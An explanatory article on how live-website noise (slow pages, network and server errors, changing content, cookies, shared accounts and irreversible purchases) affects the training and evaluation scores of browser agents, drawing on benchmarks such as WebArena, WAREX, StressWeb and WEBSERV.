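# Noise from live websites in the training and evaluation of browser agents

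## How does a browser agent work, and what counts as noise in its score?

A browser agent is an AI model that operates websites through a real browser. A person gives it a task in ordinary language, such as finding the price of a two-year protection plan for a games console on Amazon, and the model reads pages, clicks, types and scrolls until it has an answer. Developers train and test many of these agents on live websites, which are public sites they don't control. These sites change their content, load at varying speeds and sometimes block automated visitors, so an agent's score can rise or fall while the agent stays the same.

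### The loop

An attempt begins when a program opens a browser and loads a start page. The agent then receives an observation of that page. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gave its model a screenshot with numbered boxes drawn around the buttons, links and text fields. Other systems provide the page's structure as text, using either the DOM tree (the browser's internal outline of every element on the page) or the accessibility tree (a more compact version that keeps the elements useful for displaying the content). *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) offers all three formats.

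The model writes its next action based on the observation, the task and the record of earlier steps. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for training agents on live sites, provides 13 tools that let the agent click on a given pixel, type, press keys, scroll, go to an address, switch tabs or wait. The "done" tool ends the attempt and returns the final answer. Playwright, a software library for controlling a browser from code, carries out the chosen action. The website responds, the program takes a new screenshot, and the cycle starts again.

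A screenshot taken after a click may not show whether the click missed its target or the site blocked the next page. Yang and colleagues therefore add a line of text that compares the browser before and after each action. The line might indicate that a click led to no visible navigation, or that a field now contains something other than what the agent typed.

The attempt ends when the agent calls "done" or uses up its step budget. He and colleagues allowed 15 steps, and the standard OpenWebRL evaluation allows 30. An attempt can also end in an environment failure, which is a timeout, block, crash or broken page that stops it regardless of what the agent does. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one attempt, and a run is one pass over a whole set of tasks.

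### The notation

Researchers model this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. The state s is the full condition of the browser and website at each step, and the observation o is the part the agent sees. The agent picks an action a with probability π(a|h), where π is the agent's policy and h is the history of the attempt so far. The transition probability T(s'|s,a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s'.

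*WebOperator* (2025) splits the state into a persistent part (data on the server, cookies, local storage) and a temporary part (page elements, scroll position, open tabs). Much of the persistent part never appears in a screenshot. For example, a shop may mark a visitor as a probable bot several pages before it shows any sign of this.

If p₀(s₀) is the probability of starting in state s₀, the chance of a whole trajectory is a product over its steps:

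P(trajectory) = p₀(s₀) × ∏ π(aₜ|hₜ) × T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

The developer controls only the policy π. The website determines the transition function T, which the agent does not know, as *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026) points out. Zhou and colleagues host their own sites and define T as deterministic, so each action in a given state has exactly one result. On a live site, the same action in the same state can lead to different next states and different rewards. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) calls such an environment nondeterministic and cites the pop-ups and constant updates on WebVoyager's sites as an example.

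### The reward and the judge

In training, each trajectory also receives a reward, a number assigned at its end. In OpenWebRL, the reward is 1 if the agent completed the task with correctly formatted actions, −1 if the attempt broke down over repeated formatting errors, and 0 otherwise. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts many tasks, and the algorithm changes the model to make the actions in high-reward trajectories more likely. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) uses a very simple version, which raises the likelihood of the actions in successful trajectories and gives failures zero weight. Yang and colleagues use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each trajectory against others for the same task. Both methods apply the final reward to every step, so twelve sensible clicks get no credit if the thirteenth page fails to load.

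Scoring an agent requires a way to check whether it completed each task. Zhou and colleagues can write programs that inspect their own sites' databases and confirm, for example, that an order exists. An outside experimenter can't inspect a live shop's database. Many tasks also lack a single right answer. Only 22.3% of the tasks used by He and colleagues had a stable reference answer; the rest were open-ended, had too many valid answers to list, or depended on changing facts such as flight prices.

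The usual solution is a judge, a second model that reads the trajectory and decides whether the agent completed the task. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) defines its judge as a function that takes the task description, the actions and the screenshots and returns "success" or "failure". Judges sometimes disagree with human reviewers, so their verdicts have some measurement error.

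### Live and self-hosted benchmarks

Three benchmarks that use live websites recur in this literature. WebVoyager, which shares its name with He and colleagues' agent, has 643 tasks on 15 popular sites, including Amazon, Booking and GitHub. Online-Mind2Web, from Xue and colleagues, has 300 tasks on 136 sites, with difficulty graded by the number of steps a person needs. DeepShop, by Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), has 150 shopping tasks that combine product attributes, search filters and sorting preferences. WebArena, the standard self-hosted counterpart, has 812 tasks on a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. The experimenter runs these sites and can reset them to a fixed starting state.

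Zhou and colleagues avoided live sites because CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out) and unpredictable content changes obstruct fair comparison over time, but He and colleagues accepted those problems on the grounds that a useful agent has to cope with them. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) adds that simulated sites often lack the advanced date pickers, endless scrolling and embedded frames of the real web. The disagreement is partly about purpose. An agent that cannot close a pop-up is worse for its user, but if only one of two agents meets a pop-up, it disturbs the comparison between them.

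All these benchmarks report a success rate, the share of tasks that the agent solved in a run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, set out what happens with several attempts per task. Averaging the success rate over m runs gives pass@1, the estimated chance of solving a task in one attempt. Pass@k is the share of tasks solved in at least one of k independent attempts. For a task with c successes in m attempts, the estimate is

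pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) counts the ways to choose k attempts out of m; the benchmark's score is the average over tasks. With two successes in four attempts, pass@1 is 1/2 and pass@2 is 5/6. The stricter measure pass^k requires all k attempts to succeed, and for the same task pass^2 is only 1/6.

The choice of measure affects how much the web's unreliability shows in a score. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that its 8-billion-parameter agent solved 39.2% of Online-Mind2Web tasks with one attempt and 68.8% with eight. Some of that gain may come from better luck with the sites, since an agent that loses one attempt to a timeout still has seven others. Pass^k instead requires every attempt to succeed, so losing one attempt to a bad page load fails the whole task.

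### One task, two visits

Suppose an agent has to find the cheapest wireless keyboard with at least 4.5 stars, at least 500 reviews and free delivery, a task like those in DeepShop. On Monday it types the query, sets the filters and chooses "lowest price first". The list has already re-sorted when the agent clicks on the first product. The agent reports that keyboard, the judge finds that it meets every requirement, and the reward is 1.

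On Tuesday the agent performs the same actions at the same pixels. The shop's server is slower, so the results are still in their old order when the agent clicks. The click opens the page for a keyboard that satisfies all the filters but isn't the cheapest. Lyu and colleagues count a task as solved only if the result meets every stated requirement on attributes, filters and sorting, so this attempt scores 0.

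Under T, choosing the sort order might lead to a rearranged list with probability 0.9 and to a list that has not yet changed with probability 0.1. The list was rearranged on Monday but had not yet changed on Tuesday, although T and π were the same on both days. If the cheapest keyboard had sold out overnight, the difference would have been in the starting state s₀ instead. Bai and colleagues describe such a case, in which a shop's homepage displays different products on each visit, so the same sequence of actions can end very differently.

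A more careful agent would have noticed that the prices were out of order and waited. Tuesday's run failed both because the server was slow and because the agent does not check the order of the prices. But the agent behaved the same way on both days, so the difference between their results comes from the server alone.

### Four things that move a score

That difference is environment noise, which is variation in outcomes that comes from the website, the network or the browser infrastructure while the agent and task stay the same. The keyboard example isolates this noise by having the agent repeat its actions exactly, which real agents seldom do. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) model each score as a function of the task, the agent, the environment and the scorer, and a change in any of them can change the score.

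Some of the variation in an agent's score comes from the agent itself, so large variation on a live benchmark doesn't prove that the websites caused it. A language model normally samples its words from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how widely. At temperature 0, the model should give the same output each time. But when Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 programming tasks, without live websites, they still found standard deviations above 1.5 percentage points at temperature 0. They attribute this to the software that runs the models and to the environments. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model's score on a single task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679 over three runs, even though the software was reset to an identical state each time. Resetting removes the changing content and stock of a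 live shop, though delays inside the machines can still differ.

The website's influence is also hard to separate from the agent's randomness. Bjarnason and colleagues found that trajectories often diverge within the first few percent of their text, and that small early differences grow into different strategies. A new advertisement on the first page could plausibly start a similar divergence. The attempt might then fail twenty steps later with no error message, and the failure would look like an ordinary mistake by the agent.

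The judge contributes its own variation when it gives two verdicts on the same trajectory. The fourth influence is the choice of tasks, since any benchmark is a sample from all the things people might want done, and another sample would contain easier or harder ones. Mustahsan and colleagues separate this last part from the rest. For n tasks with m attempts each, the variance of the average score is

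Var = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(n × m)

Here σ_b² is the variance between tasks, which reflects their difficulty, and σ_w² is the variance between attempts at the same task. On a live site, σ_w² combines variation from the agent's sampling, the website and the judge. More attempts per task shrink only the second term. With 400 attempts in total and a σ_b² five times as large as σ_w², 100 tasks with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with forty attempts each. Using more tasks with fewer attempts each suits someone estimating general ability. When two agents are compared on one fixed list of tasks, both face the same difficulty, and the variation between attempts matters more.

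### Scatter, drift and bias

The formula assumes that attempts are independent. Random scatter between independent attempts averages out, so quadrupling the number of attempts halves its contribution to the standard error. Forty attempts during the same outage are not independent, because the outage affects all of them.

Drift is a lasting change in a website that alters a task's difficulty or correct answer. Xue and colleagues sampled 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a dataset published in 2023, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. Akkil and colleagues counted more than 75 WebVoyager tasks with fixed calendar dates, many of which have since passed. An agent that attempts to book a hotel for January 2024 will fail every time.

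Bias shifts the results of every attempt under a given set-up in the same direction. Akkil and colleagues give the example of ESPN, a sports site that may show or hide whole sports on its homepage depending on the visitor's location, which makes the same task harder from one country than from another. Evaluators can introduce bias too. Some teams count a CAPTCHA as a failure while others do not say how they handled it, and one company changed a task that required a five-star recipe to accept 4.5 stars or more. Repeating the run makes the score more precise but does not remove the bias.

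Even random environment failures bias an agent's score downward, because a timeout can turn a success into a failure but hardly ever the reverse. Suppose an agent would solve a share p of its tasks if websites never failed, and environment failures disrupt a share q of attempts regardless of the task. If the evaluator counts the disrupted attempts as failures, the average score over many attempts approaches p × (1 − q). An agent with p = 0.70 scores 63% when q is 0.10 and 68.6% when q is 0.02. Two laboratories with these failure rates could each test the agent thousands of times and still report scores more than five points apart.

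## How do slow pages and failed requests change what an agent does?

The estimate p × (1 − q) covers only faults that end an attempt. When a page is slow, the attempt usually continues, but the agent then acts on a page that is partly loaded or about to change.

### From request to click

On many shopping sites, when an agent opens a results page, the server first sends little more than a header, a column of filters and some scripts. The browser displays the header and filters at once, and the scripts then request the products and add them as the data arrives. Advertisements and cookie notices often load later still, and they push the existing content down or cover it.

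The program that runs the agent can take a screenshot before the page has responded to the last action. The model then needs a few seconds to choose its next action, and the page can keep changing during that time, so the agent may click on a page that no longer matches the screenshot.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, studied late clicks. Their concern is security, but one of their examples needs no attacker. On the Forbes homepage, an advertisement loaded after the article links and covered part of the area the agent was about to click, so the click could open the advertisement. They write Bind(a, s) for the element that action a refers to when the page is in state s. If s_c is the state at the time of the screenshot and s_u the state at the time of the click, the action goes astray when

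s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

An agent that clicks by pixel coordinates hits whatever is at that point when the click arrives. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents, and those that clicked by coordinates failed when the layout changed. Agents that named an element in the page's code often reached the right one, or got an error if it was gone. An error is better than a wrong click because it lets the agent detect the problem. Naming the element doesn't help if it stays in place but its content changes, such as when a price refreshes just before the agent clicks "buy".

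### What an early screenshot leads to

If the screenshot is taken before the page responds to a successful click, the agent sees the old page and may conclude that it missed. If it clicks again, it can hit whatever has since appeared in that spot or add a duplicate item to the basket. It may instead decide that the button is broken and look for another way to do the task. If a shop's page layout has loaded but its products haven't, the agent may report that the shop has no products.

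Each detour uses up some of the agent's limited steps. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) shows how much this can hurt performance, though the cause there was a conversion error and not a slow page. The software placed every click at three quarters of its intended coordinates, so the agent kept missing its targets. Of 24 tasks, 67% ran to the step limit. A version that corrected the coordinates reduced this to 4% and raised the number of solved tasks from 8 to 20. That version contained other changes too, but Han credits most of the gain to the correction. A slow page spoils only some clicks, so the loss should be smaller, but the agent wastes steps in the same way.

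Han also describes the opposite mistake, in which the model gave up on an action that had worked. The model clicked successfully inside an embedded frame, but the software reported "no detectable change" because it was monitoring only the main page.

### Choosing when to look

Software testers faced this problem before agents existed. They call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, and one cause is a script that checks a page before the page has finished updating. *WaitLens* (Ikeura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several remedies from web testing. One tool, WEFix, analyses changes in the browser's interface and generates wait conditions from them. Another method works out which changes to the page should occur between two scripted actions. Both can work from a script written in advance, but an agent picks its next action only after seeing the page,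 so its software must judge whether the page is ready without knowing what should appear.

The simplest way to handle slow pages is to pause for a fixed time after each action. Ikeura and colleagues measured how well this works in the mobile apps of Meituan, a Chinese local-services company. Testers marked when each screen had responded well enough for the next decision. Over 3,868 interactions, a one-second pause ended too early 71.8% of the time. The share fell to 23.6% for two seconds, 8.0% for five, 2.3% for ten and 0.1% for twenty.

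These rates are per action, so the risk grows over a task. If early screenshots occurred independently, an agent taking 15 actions with a five-second pause for each would have a 72% chance of at least one. A ten-second pause would cut that to 29%, but the agent would spend two and a half minutes waiting. Not every early screenshot ruins a task, and Ikeura and colleagues could not measure how many did because they replayed recordings.

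A pause that is long enough on one network can be too short on another. The screens in that test were ready after about two seconds on average, but in a separate, smaller sample of 468 clicks on cheap phones with slow connections, the median was 6.97 seconds. A five-second pause would have ended too early for more than half of those clicks, compared with 8.0% in the larger test.

Another rule is to wait for the load event, which the browser sends when a page has finished loading. This works on sites that load a new page after each click. But many modern sites are single-page applications, which load once and then use scripts to replace parts of the page, so a click may not produce a new load event. Grafana's *waitForLoadState*, a documentation page for a browser-testing tool, states that the wait ends immediately if the event has already occurred. An agent that relies on this wait may therefore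 take its screenshot of a single-page application straight after the click.

Software can also wait for network quiet, a period in which no requests remain open. Grafana discourages this because some sites send requests so often that the network may never go quiet. Biome, a code-checking tool, also discourages it through its rule *noPlaywrightNetworkidle*, describing the signal as unreliable and a possible source of flaky tests. The network can also go quiet too soon, while a script is still drawing the results or just before a timer starts another request.

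*ProgramDistill* (2026), which turns recordings of web applications into programming tasks, waits until no tracked requests are open and the page's DOM has stayed the same for 400 milliseconds. The DOM check catches updates from timers or permanently open connections. But a countdown clock can keep the DOM changing forever, so the wait is limited to ten seconds. ProgramDistill discards recordings that never settle. In a benchmark, the same policy would tend to remove the busiest sites.

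Playwright, the browser-control library, checks the target of a click instead of the whole page. According to Playwright's *Auto-waiting* documentation, a click on a named element goes ahead only once the element is visible, has stopped moving, is enabled and has nothing covering it. If the checks don't pass in time, the click fails with an error. These checks prevent many clicks on unfinished buttons, but they would not have prevented the mistake in the keyboard task, because the first product in the unsorted list would have passed them all despite being the wrong keyboard.

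Some systems let the agent decide when to wait. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a tool that pauses until specified text, such as a "loading" message, appears or disappears. This lets the agent use what it knows about the task, but it has to notice that the page is unfinished, which screenshots do not always show. Ikeura and colleagues trained a model to judge from a series of screenshots whether a page was ready. It waited 2.2 seconds on average and stopped waiting too early in 15.6% of cases, compared with 13.2% for a fixed three-second pause. In one of the model's errors, a merchant's page looked complete, but the price of a voucher then changed.

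All of these rules need a timeout, and systems differ in what they do when it expires. Ikeura and colleagues' software passes on the latest screenshot, whether or not the page is ready. ProgramDistill drops the recording, and others return an error. So a slow page can be counted as an agent's mistake, missing data or an environment failure, depending on the system.

### How WEBSERV decides that a page is ready

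*WEBSERV* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an environment for training web agents by reinforcement learning, with a separate web server for each agent. The software intercepts fetch and XMLHttpRequest, the two functions that page scripts commonly use to request data, and counts the open requests. After each action, it holds back the next observation until the count has stayed at zero for a set period, for example 500 milliseconds. If the timeout comes first, the agent or the training program receives an explicit error.

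This method doesn't depend on load events, so it works on single-page applications. It also adapts to the server, so the agent waits only for the half-second idle period after a fast reply. Images and messages over an open connection do not pass through the two functions, and a script can change the page after its last request has finished, so Lu and colleagues overstate the method's reliability when they write that it guarantees fully rendered content.

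Agents score higher in WEBSERV than in the original WebArena. GPT-4o rose from 10.0% to 43.3% on tasks from WebArena's code-hosting site, and from 11.1% to 20.0% on tasks from its shopping site. But WEBSERV also shortens the page text and marks which elements are clickable. When Lu and colleagues removed only those marks, GPT-4o fell to 23.3% on the code-hosting tasks. They didn't test removing the waiting method, so its share of the gain is unknown. Legal constraints at their company also kept them from running large-scale tests on commercial live sites, where constant background requests are most likely to make the counter fail.

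### WAREX: network and server errors

To measure the effect of a fault directly, an experimenter can create it on purpose and compare the scores with and without it. Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, do this with a proxy, a program that sits between the agent's browser and the website and can alter what passes through. The agent and the benchmark need no changes. Kara and colleagues tested three kinds of fault:

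- For a network error, the proxy adds a ten-second delay and shows an error page in place of the content.
- For a server error, it returns code 500, which indicates a failure on the server.
- For a script fault, it delays the page's JavaScript files by ten seconds, so buttons or images may be missing or broken.

Kara and colleagues ran three agents, all using GPT-4o. The SteP agent attempted 660 WebArena tasks, and a basic agent attempted the 112 tasks of REAL, a benchmark of replicas of popular sites. The WebVoyager agent attempted all of its own live-site tasks. In a further test, they told the agents to refresh the page after a temporary error. The table gives the success rates in percent.

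| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error | Server error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| REAL | 17.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| WebVoyager | 42 | 2 | 41 | 30 | 41 |

Network errors removed 70% to 95% of each agent's successes. On WebArena, the average attempt shrank from 12.6 steps to 3.2 because the agent declared tasks impossible as soon as it saw the error page. On WebVoyager, the average attempt grew from 17.1 steps to 24.4. An evaluator who checked only unusually short attempts for network errors would miss these longer ones.

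The refresh instruction brought WebVoyager almost back to its normal score. The sites were available again on a second try, so most of the loss came from the agent's response to a temporary fault. The instruction did not help with network errors on REAL, where attempts lengthened from 6.3 to 19.0 steps and the agent solved four tasks instead of five. In the later journal version, Kara and colleagues (2026) also train a model on examples of recovering from such faults.

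Script delays had less consistent effects. On WebVoyager's live sites, success rose by about 2%, a change small enough to be chance. WebArena and REAL load fewer scripts, so each delayed file hurt performance more. Kara and colleagues also found that agents controlled through Playwright got worse once script delays passed five seconds, while the agent controlled through Selenium, an older library, got worse only after thirty. The libraries may well wait differently, but the Selenium agent was also the only one tested on live sites, so the difference could come from the websites instead.

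### StressWeb: actions that do nothing

A slow or overloaded page can also ignore a click. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this on ten artificial websites with 149 tasks. In one condition, each click or text entry fails with probability 0.35. Three others interrupt the agent with pop-ups, make the layout irregular, or fill the page's code with decoy elements. The last two require a double click where a single click used to work, one with a notice on the page and one without. Eight models each attempt every task under all six conditions and on the normal site.

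The scores below are the percentage of checkpoints passed. Checkpoints are intermediate goals, such as reaching the right page, so these scores cannot be compared with the success rates in WAREX.

| Model | Normal site | Failed actions | Pop-ups | Double click, no notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 46.7 | 40.1 | 38.0 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 52.7 | 43.4 | 40.9 | 24.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0 | 39.7 | 38.5 | 24.1 |
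| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0 | 47.7 | 42.3 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.5 | 47.5 | 45.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3 | 51.3 | 49.0 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.5 | 45.5 | 39.8 | 23.4 |
| o4-mini | 61.4 | 54.0 | 50.3 | 33.7 |

Failed actions lowered the models' scores by 3.3 to 10.0 points. The average fell from 53.9% to 46.1%, about the same as with an irregular layout (45.8%) and lower than with decoy elements (49.8%). The double-click rule, which made buttons work in an unfamiliar way, lowered the average much further, to 26.2%, and a notice on the page raised it only to 31.3%.

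Human testers completed every task in all conditions. They averaged 7.0 steps on the normal site and 10.3 when actions could fail. With a 35% failure rate, repeating each failed action until it works takes an average of 1/(1 − 0.35) = 1.54 tries per action, or 10.8 steps per task, so the testers appear to have done little more than retry. The models averaged 62 steps on the normal site, out of a maximum of 100, which left them less room for retries.

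When actions could fail, the share of attempts in which the agent took the same action two or more times in a row rose from 58.4% to 83.2%. Repeating an action was often the right response in this experiment, because the first one had no effect. On a slow live site, however, the first click may just be delayed, and clicking again can order the item twice. An agent may be unable to tell from the screenshot alone whether a click failed or is delayed, so training on one case could teach it the wrong habit for the other.

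### SCAFFOLD: short delays and a seven-day gap

WAREX and StressWeb use fairly severe faults. *SCAFFOLD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests milder ones on WebArena, with three methods that let an agent build up reusable skills, such as a short program for logging in. The first test added a random delay of 0 to 3 seconds before every action. The second shuffled page attributes that don't affect how the site works, such as the internal names of elements, each time a page loaded. The third repeated the original evaluation seven days later. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three runs, with the change from the original score in brackets.

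| Method | Original | Delay | Shuffled attributes | Seven days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillWeaver | 29.1 | 25.3 (−3.8) | 24.7 (−4.4) | 26.5 (−2.6) |
| SkillRL | 31.6 | 28.0 (−3.6) | 27.6 (−4.0) | 28.9 (−2.7) |
| SCAFFOLD | 42.7 | 40.9 (−1.8) | 40.6 (−2.1) | 41.4 (−1.3) |

According to He, Zhang and colleagues, SCAFFOLD's losses are smaller because it finds elements by their role on the page ("the search input") rather than by their internal names, and because it checks the result of each skill and retries once if the result is wrong.

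The seven-day test is close to a control, because WebArena's self-hosted sites don't receive new stock or a redesign during the week. All three scores still fell, by 1.3 to 2.7 points. The standard deviation between runs was at most 1.0 point, so the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of at most about 0.8. The drops for SkillWeaver and SkillRL are more than three times that, so random variation between runs is an unlikely explanation. Data left over from earlier runs or a small difference in set-up could have lowered all three scores, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

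Whatever lowered the later scores may also have affected the delay test. Compared with the seven-day scores instead of the originals, scores with the delay were 1.2 points lower for SkillWeaver, 0.9 for SkillRL and 0.5 for SCAFFOLD. The standard error is up to 0.8, so none of these drops is clearly different from zero. Scores with shuffled attributes were 1.8, 1.3 and 0.8 points lower than the seven-day scores, respectively, which is slightly stronger evidence of an effect.

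The delay also imitates a slow network imperfectly, because it comes before the agent's action, when the previous page has already had time to load. A slow server delays the response after the action, when taking a screenshot too early causes problems. On a self-hosted site with little moving content, a pause before the click may even help the agent.

### From sensitivity to real losses

These experiments measure how sensitive an agent is to a fault, but not how often the fault occurs on real websites. The loss in a live score depends on both. If a share f of attempts meets a fault that lowers the success rate from p₀ to p₁, the average score falls by

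f × (p₀ − p₁)

In WAREX, server errors lowered success for WebVoyager by 12 points. If 5% of live attempts met such an error, the average score would fall by 0.6 points, and at 25% it would fall by 3. Network errors lowered success by 40 points, so at the same rates they would reduce the average by 2 and 10 points. WAREX took its fault types from studies published between 2005 and 2011, which show that such failures were common then but not how often they happen now. It also measured these drops with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer agents may recover better.

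Measurements of page speed only partly show the delays a browser agent will face. HTTP Archive, which tracks the performance of millions of websites, follows Google's standard, which rates a page as good if its main content appears within 2.5 seconds. *LCP phase breakdown* (2026) reports a median time to the first byte of a page of 647 milliseconds for phone users across 189,915 sites. These figures describe visits by people, and a server may respond differently to an automated browser in a data centre. The main content can also appear well before a filtered list has finished updating.

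The median load time also doesn't show the slow loads that cause most of the problems. If load times are independent, an agent that loads 20 pages in one attempt has a 64% chance of getting at least one load from the slowest 5%.

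## How do site content, shared sessions and blocking make two visits differ?

A website can differ between an agent's visits even when pages load quickly and every click registers. The site may show different products, still hold records from an earlier attempt, or block a browser that has sent too many requests. These differences are all part of the starting state s₀.

### Content that changes between visits

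In WebGym, Bai and colleagues describe a shop homepage that changes. Suppose a task there asks for the price of a pair of headphones. On the first visit, the headphones are among the homepage offers, and the agent reaches the price with one click. An hour later, other offers have replaced them, so the agent has to search, filter the results and open the right page. A careful agent can solve both versions, but in WebGym's best training run, attempts at easy tasks ended after 10 steps, so a few extra clicks could decide the reward.

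When a price or stock level changes, the correct answer can change too. A judge can account for this if it checks the answer against screenshots from the same visit, but a stored answer goes out of date. In WebGym, a stored answer overrides the judge wherever the original benchmark supplied one. This probably affects few tasks, because BrowseComp and GAIA-Web, the two benchmarks that Bai and colleagues name as having such answers, contributed fewer than 1,400 of the nearly 300,000 tasks.

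A recording of one visit can also be a poor standard for judging another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawBench*, had a person complete each of 153 everyday tasks on live sites, and a judge then compared each agent's attempt with that recording. One task asked for a Big Mac and a 20-piece box of McNuggets from the food-delivery service DoorDash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a 20-piece item, and the judge objected that it was not two ten-piece boxes, which is presumably what the person had ordered. The menu may have changed between the visits, or the person may have chosen a different item. The agent also failed at the checkout, so the objection did not decide the verdict.

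Many sites run A/B tests, showing different versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors and comparing the results. A site commonly records the visitor's version in a cookie, a small record stored in the browser, so that the visitor keeps seeing the same version. An agent that keeps its cookies between attempts therefore gets the same version each time, while one that starts each attempt with an empty browser is randomly assigned a version each time.

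This affects how much repetition helps. Suppose half of all visitors see a version on which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, and the other half see one on which it succeeds 40% of the time. The average over both versions is 60%. For 100 attempts, the standard error around that average is

- √(0.24/100) = 4.9 points with an empty browser each time
- √(0.20/100 + 0.04) = 20.5 points with the same cookies throughout

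Extra attempts with the same cookies do not reduce the 0.04 variance between the two versions. The experimenter would measure one version of the site precisely without knowing that another exists.

Location, like a stored version, can give repeated visits the same content. If a site selects its content by country, every attempt from one data centre gets the same selection, even if the experimenter clears the browser between attempts.

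Starting each attempt with an empty browser also has a drawback, because sites tend to show cookie notices and sign-up offers to new visitors. An ordinary cookie notice probably lowers scores less than the disruptive pop-ups in StressWeb, which lowered them by about 11 points on average. But an agent that starts with an empty browser sees the notice in every attempt, while one that keeps its cookies may see it only once. Two laboratories that handle cookies differently could therefore get different average scores for the same agent.

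Zhang and colleagues say a second run of their benchmark may not match the first, for reasons that include layout changes, A/B tests, region and account state. The cost of live testing limited how many repeat trials they could report, so their results don't show how large these differences are. Bai and colleagues give the changing homepage as an example but don't measure its effect either.

### What an earlier attempt leaves behind

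The agent's own earlier attempts can change a site too. For example, a task might ask for the total price after adding a kettle to the basket. If the previous attempt left a toaster there, the agent can do everything right and still report the wrong total.

Starting each attempt with an empty browser doesn't always empty the shopping basket. The site usually finds the basket of a visitor without an account through a cookie, so deleting the cookie leaves the next attempt with an empty basket. But the site stores an account holder's basket in its own database, so an agent that logs in to the same account from a completely new browser can still find a toaster left there by an earlier attempt.

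Zhang and colleagues start Chrome with a fresh profile for each attempt, in an isolated container with its own files and processes. Yang and colleagues use a similar design for training in OpenWebRL, where each trajectory runs in its own sandbox with a separate browser and a separate program to control it. The sandboxes run on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across a group of machines.

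This prevents attempts from interfering with each other. Cookies from one attempt cannot log the next one in or fill its basket. A browser crash ends one attempt and leaves the others running. A memory leak, in which a program gradually takes up more memory than it needs, cannot build up over hundreds of attempts and slow down the later ones.

Yang and colleagues also say that the sandboxes keep a site's side effects from contaminating other trajectories. That is true of anything the site stores in the browser, but not of what it stores in its own database, which is outside the sandbox. Two sandboxes that log in to the same account share its basket, order history and settings. They may also share a network address, which the site can use to link their visits.

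### A separate server for each agent

An experimenter who hosts the websites can also isolate the server. Many training systems give each agent its own browser but connect all the browsers to one copy of the site. Lu and colleagues report that WebAgent-R1, an earlier training system, uses this arrangement, and they warn that it can cause interference and unstable training.

If two agents share an account and both are told to "cancel the most recent order", the first to finish cancels the order that the task's author had in mind. The slower agent then finds an older order at the top of the list and cancels that one. Both followed the instruction, but a program that checks the database for the intended cancellation may pass the second agent because of the first one's cancellation, or fail both because an extra order was cancelled.

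A self-hosted site is also no longer deterministic for an agent that shares the server with others, because they can change the site's state between the agent's screenshot and its click. The site is then as unpredictable to that agent as a live one.

WEBSERV avoids this by giving each agent a separate server. The main obstacle to doing so had been storage. With Docker, the usual container software, one copy of the WebArena shop takes 6.78 GiB, partly because Docker copies a whole multi-gigabyte file when an agent changes any part of it. WEBSERV instead uses Incus, a container system that lets all the copies read from one original and stores only the blocks each agent changes, which takes 28 MiB per copy. For 200 agents, total storage falls from over 1,300 GiB to less than 6 GiB. Start-up time falls from 9.0 seconds to 1.8, while memory use rises slightly, from 1.63 to 1.74 GiB per copy.

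The software can also clone a running server. A training program can save the site's state halfway through a task, let the agent try one continuation, and then return to the saved state to try another.

Lu and colleagues tested WEBSERV on a shop, a content management system and a code-hosting site because tasks there change data on the server. They left out WebArena's map and its copy of Wikipedia, where agents only read. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 57.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 51.8% for WebAgent-R1. But it had already scored 54.1% before reinforcement learning, after imitating successful trajectories from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and the two systems started from different models. Lu and colleagues did not compare shared and separate servers, so how much isolation helps remains unknown.

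### Purchases and posts on live sites

An experimenter cannot reset a live shop. After a purchase, the shop has one fewer item in stock, a bank has processed a payment, and the account has a new order in its history. Cancelling the order may return the item to stock, but the history then shows both the purchase and the cancellation. Similarly, deleting a forum post does not undo the notifications and replies it triggered. A second attempt would start from a different state, and hundreds of attempts would mean hundreds of real orders.

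Most live benchmarks avoid real purchases, bookings and applications by choosing tasks that mainly involve finding information. Zhang and colleagues wanted tasks that end in one of these actions, so they stop each attempt just before the action takes effect. While a person completes the task for the reference recording, an annotator identifies the request that would submit the purchase, booking or application, including its address and the data it must contain. When an agent's browser later sends a matching request, the software records the contents and blocks the request before it reaches the site. All other requests go through, so the agent still uses the real search pages, logins and forms.

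The method works only if a single request makes the action final. Zhang and colleagues exclude tasks with several irreversible steps, uncontrolled changes to account settings, and payments that they cannot safely intercept. In the 153 human recordings, the software caught every final request and blocked no ordinary navigation.

Eight models made 1,224 attempts, and the software captured a final request in 111 of them. The judge passed 215 attempts, so at least 104 passes had no captured final request. Those passes are presumably explained by the judge's rules, which also accept an attempt that completes all the earlier steps and is then blocked at a permitted end point.

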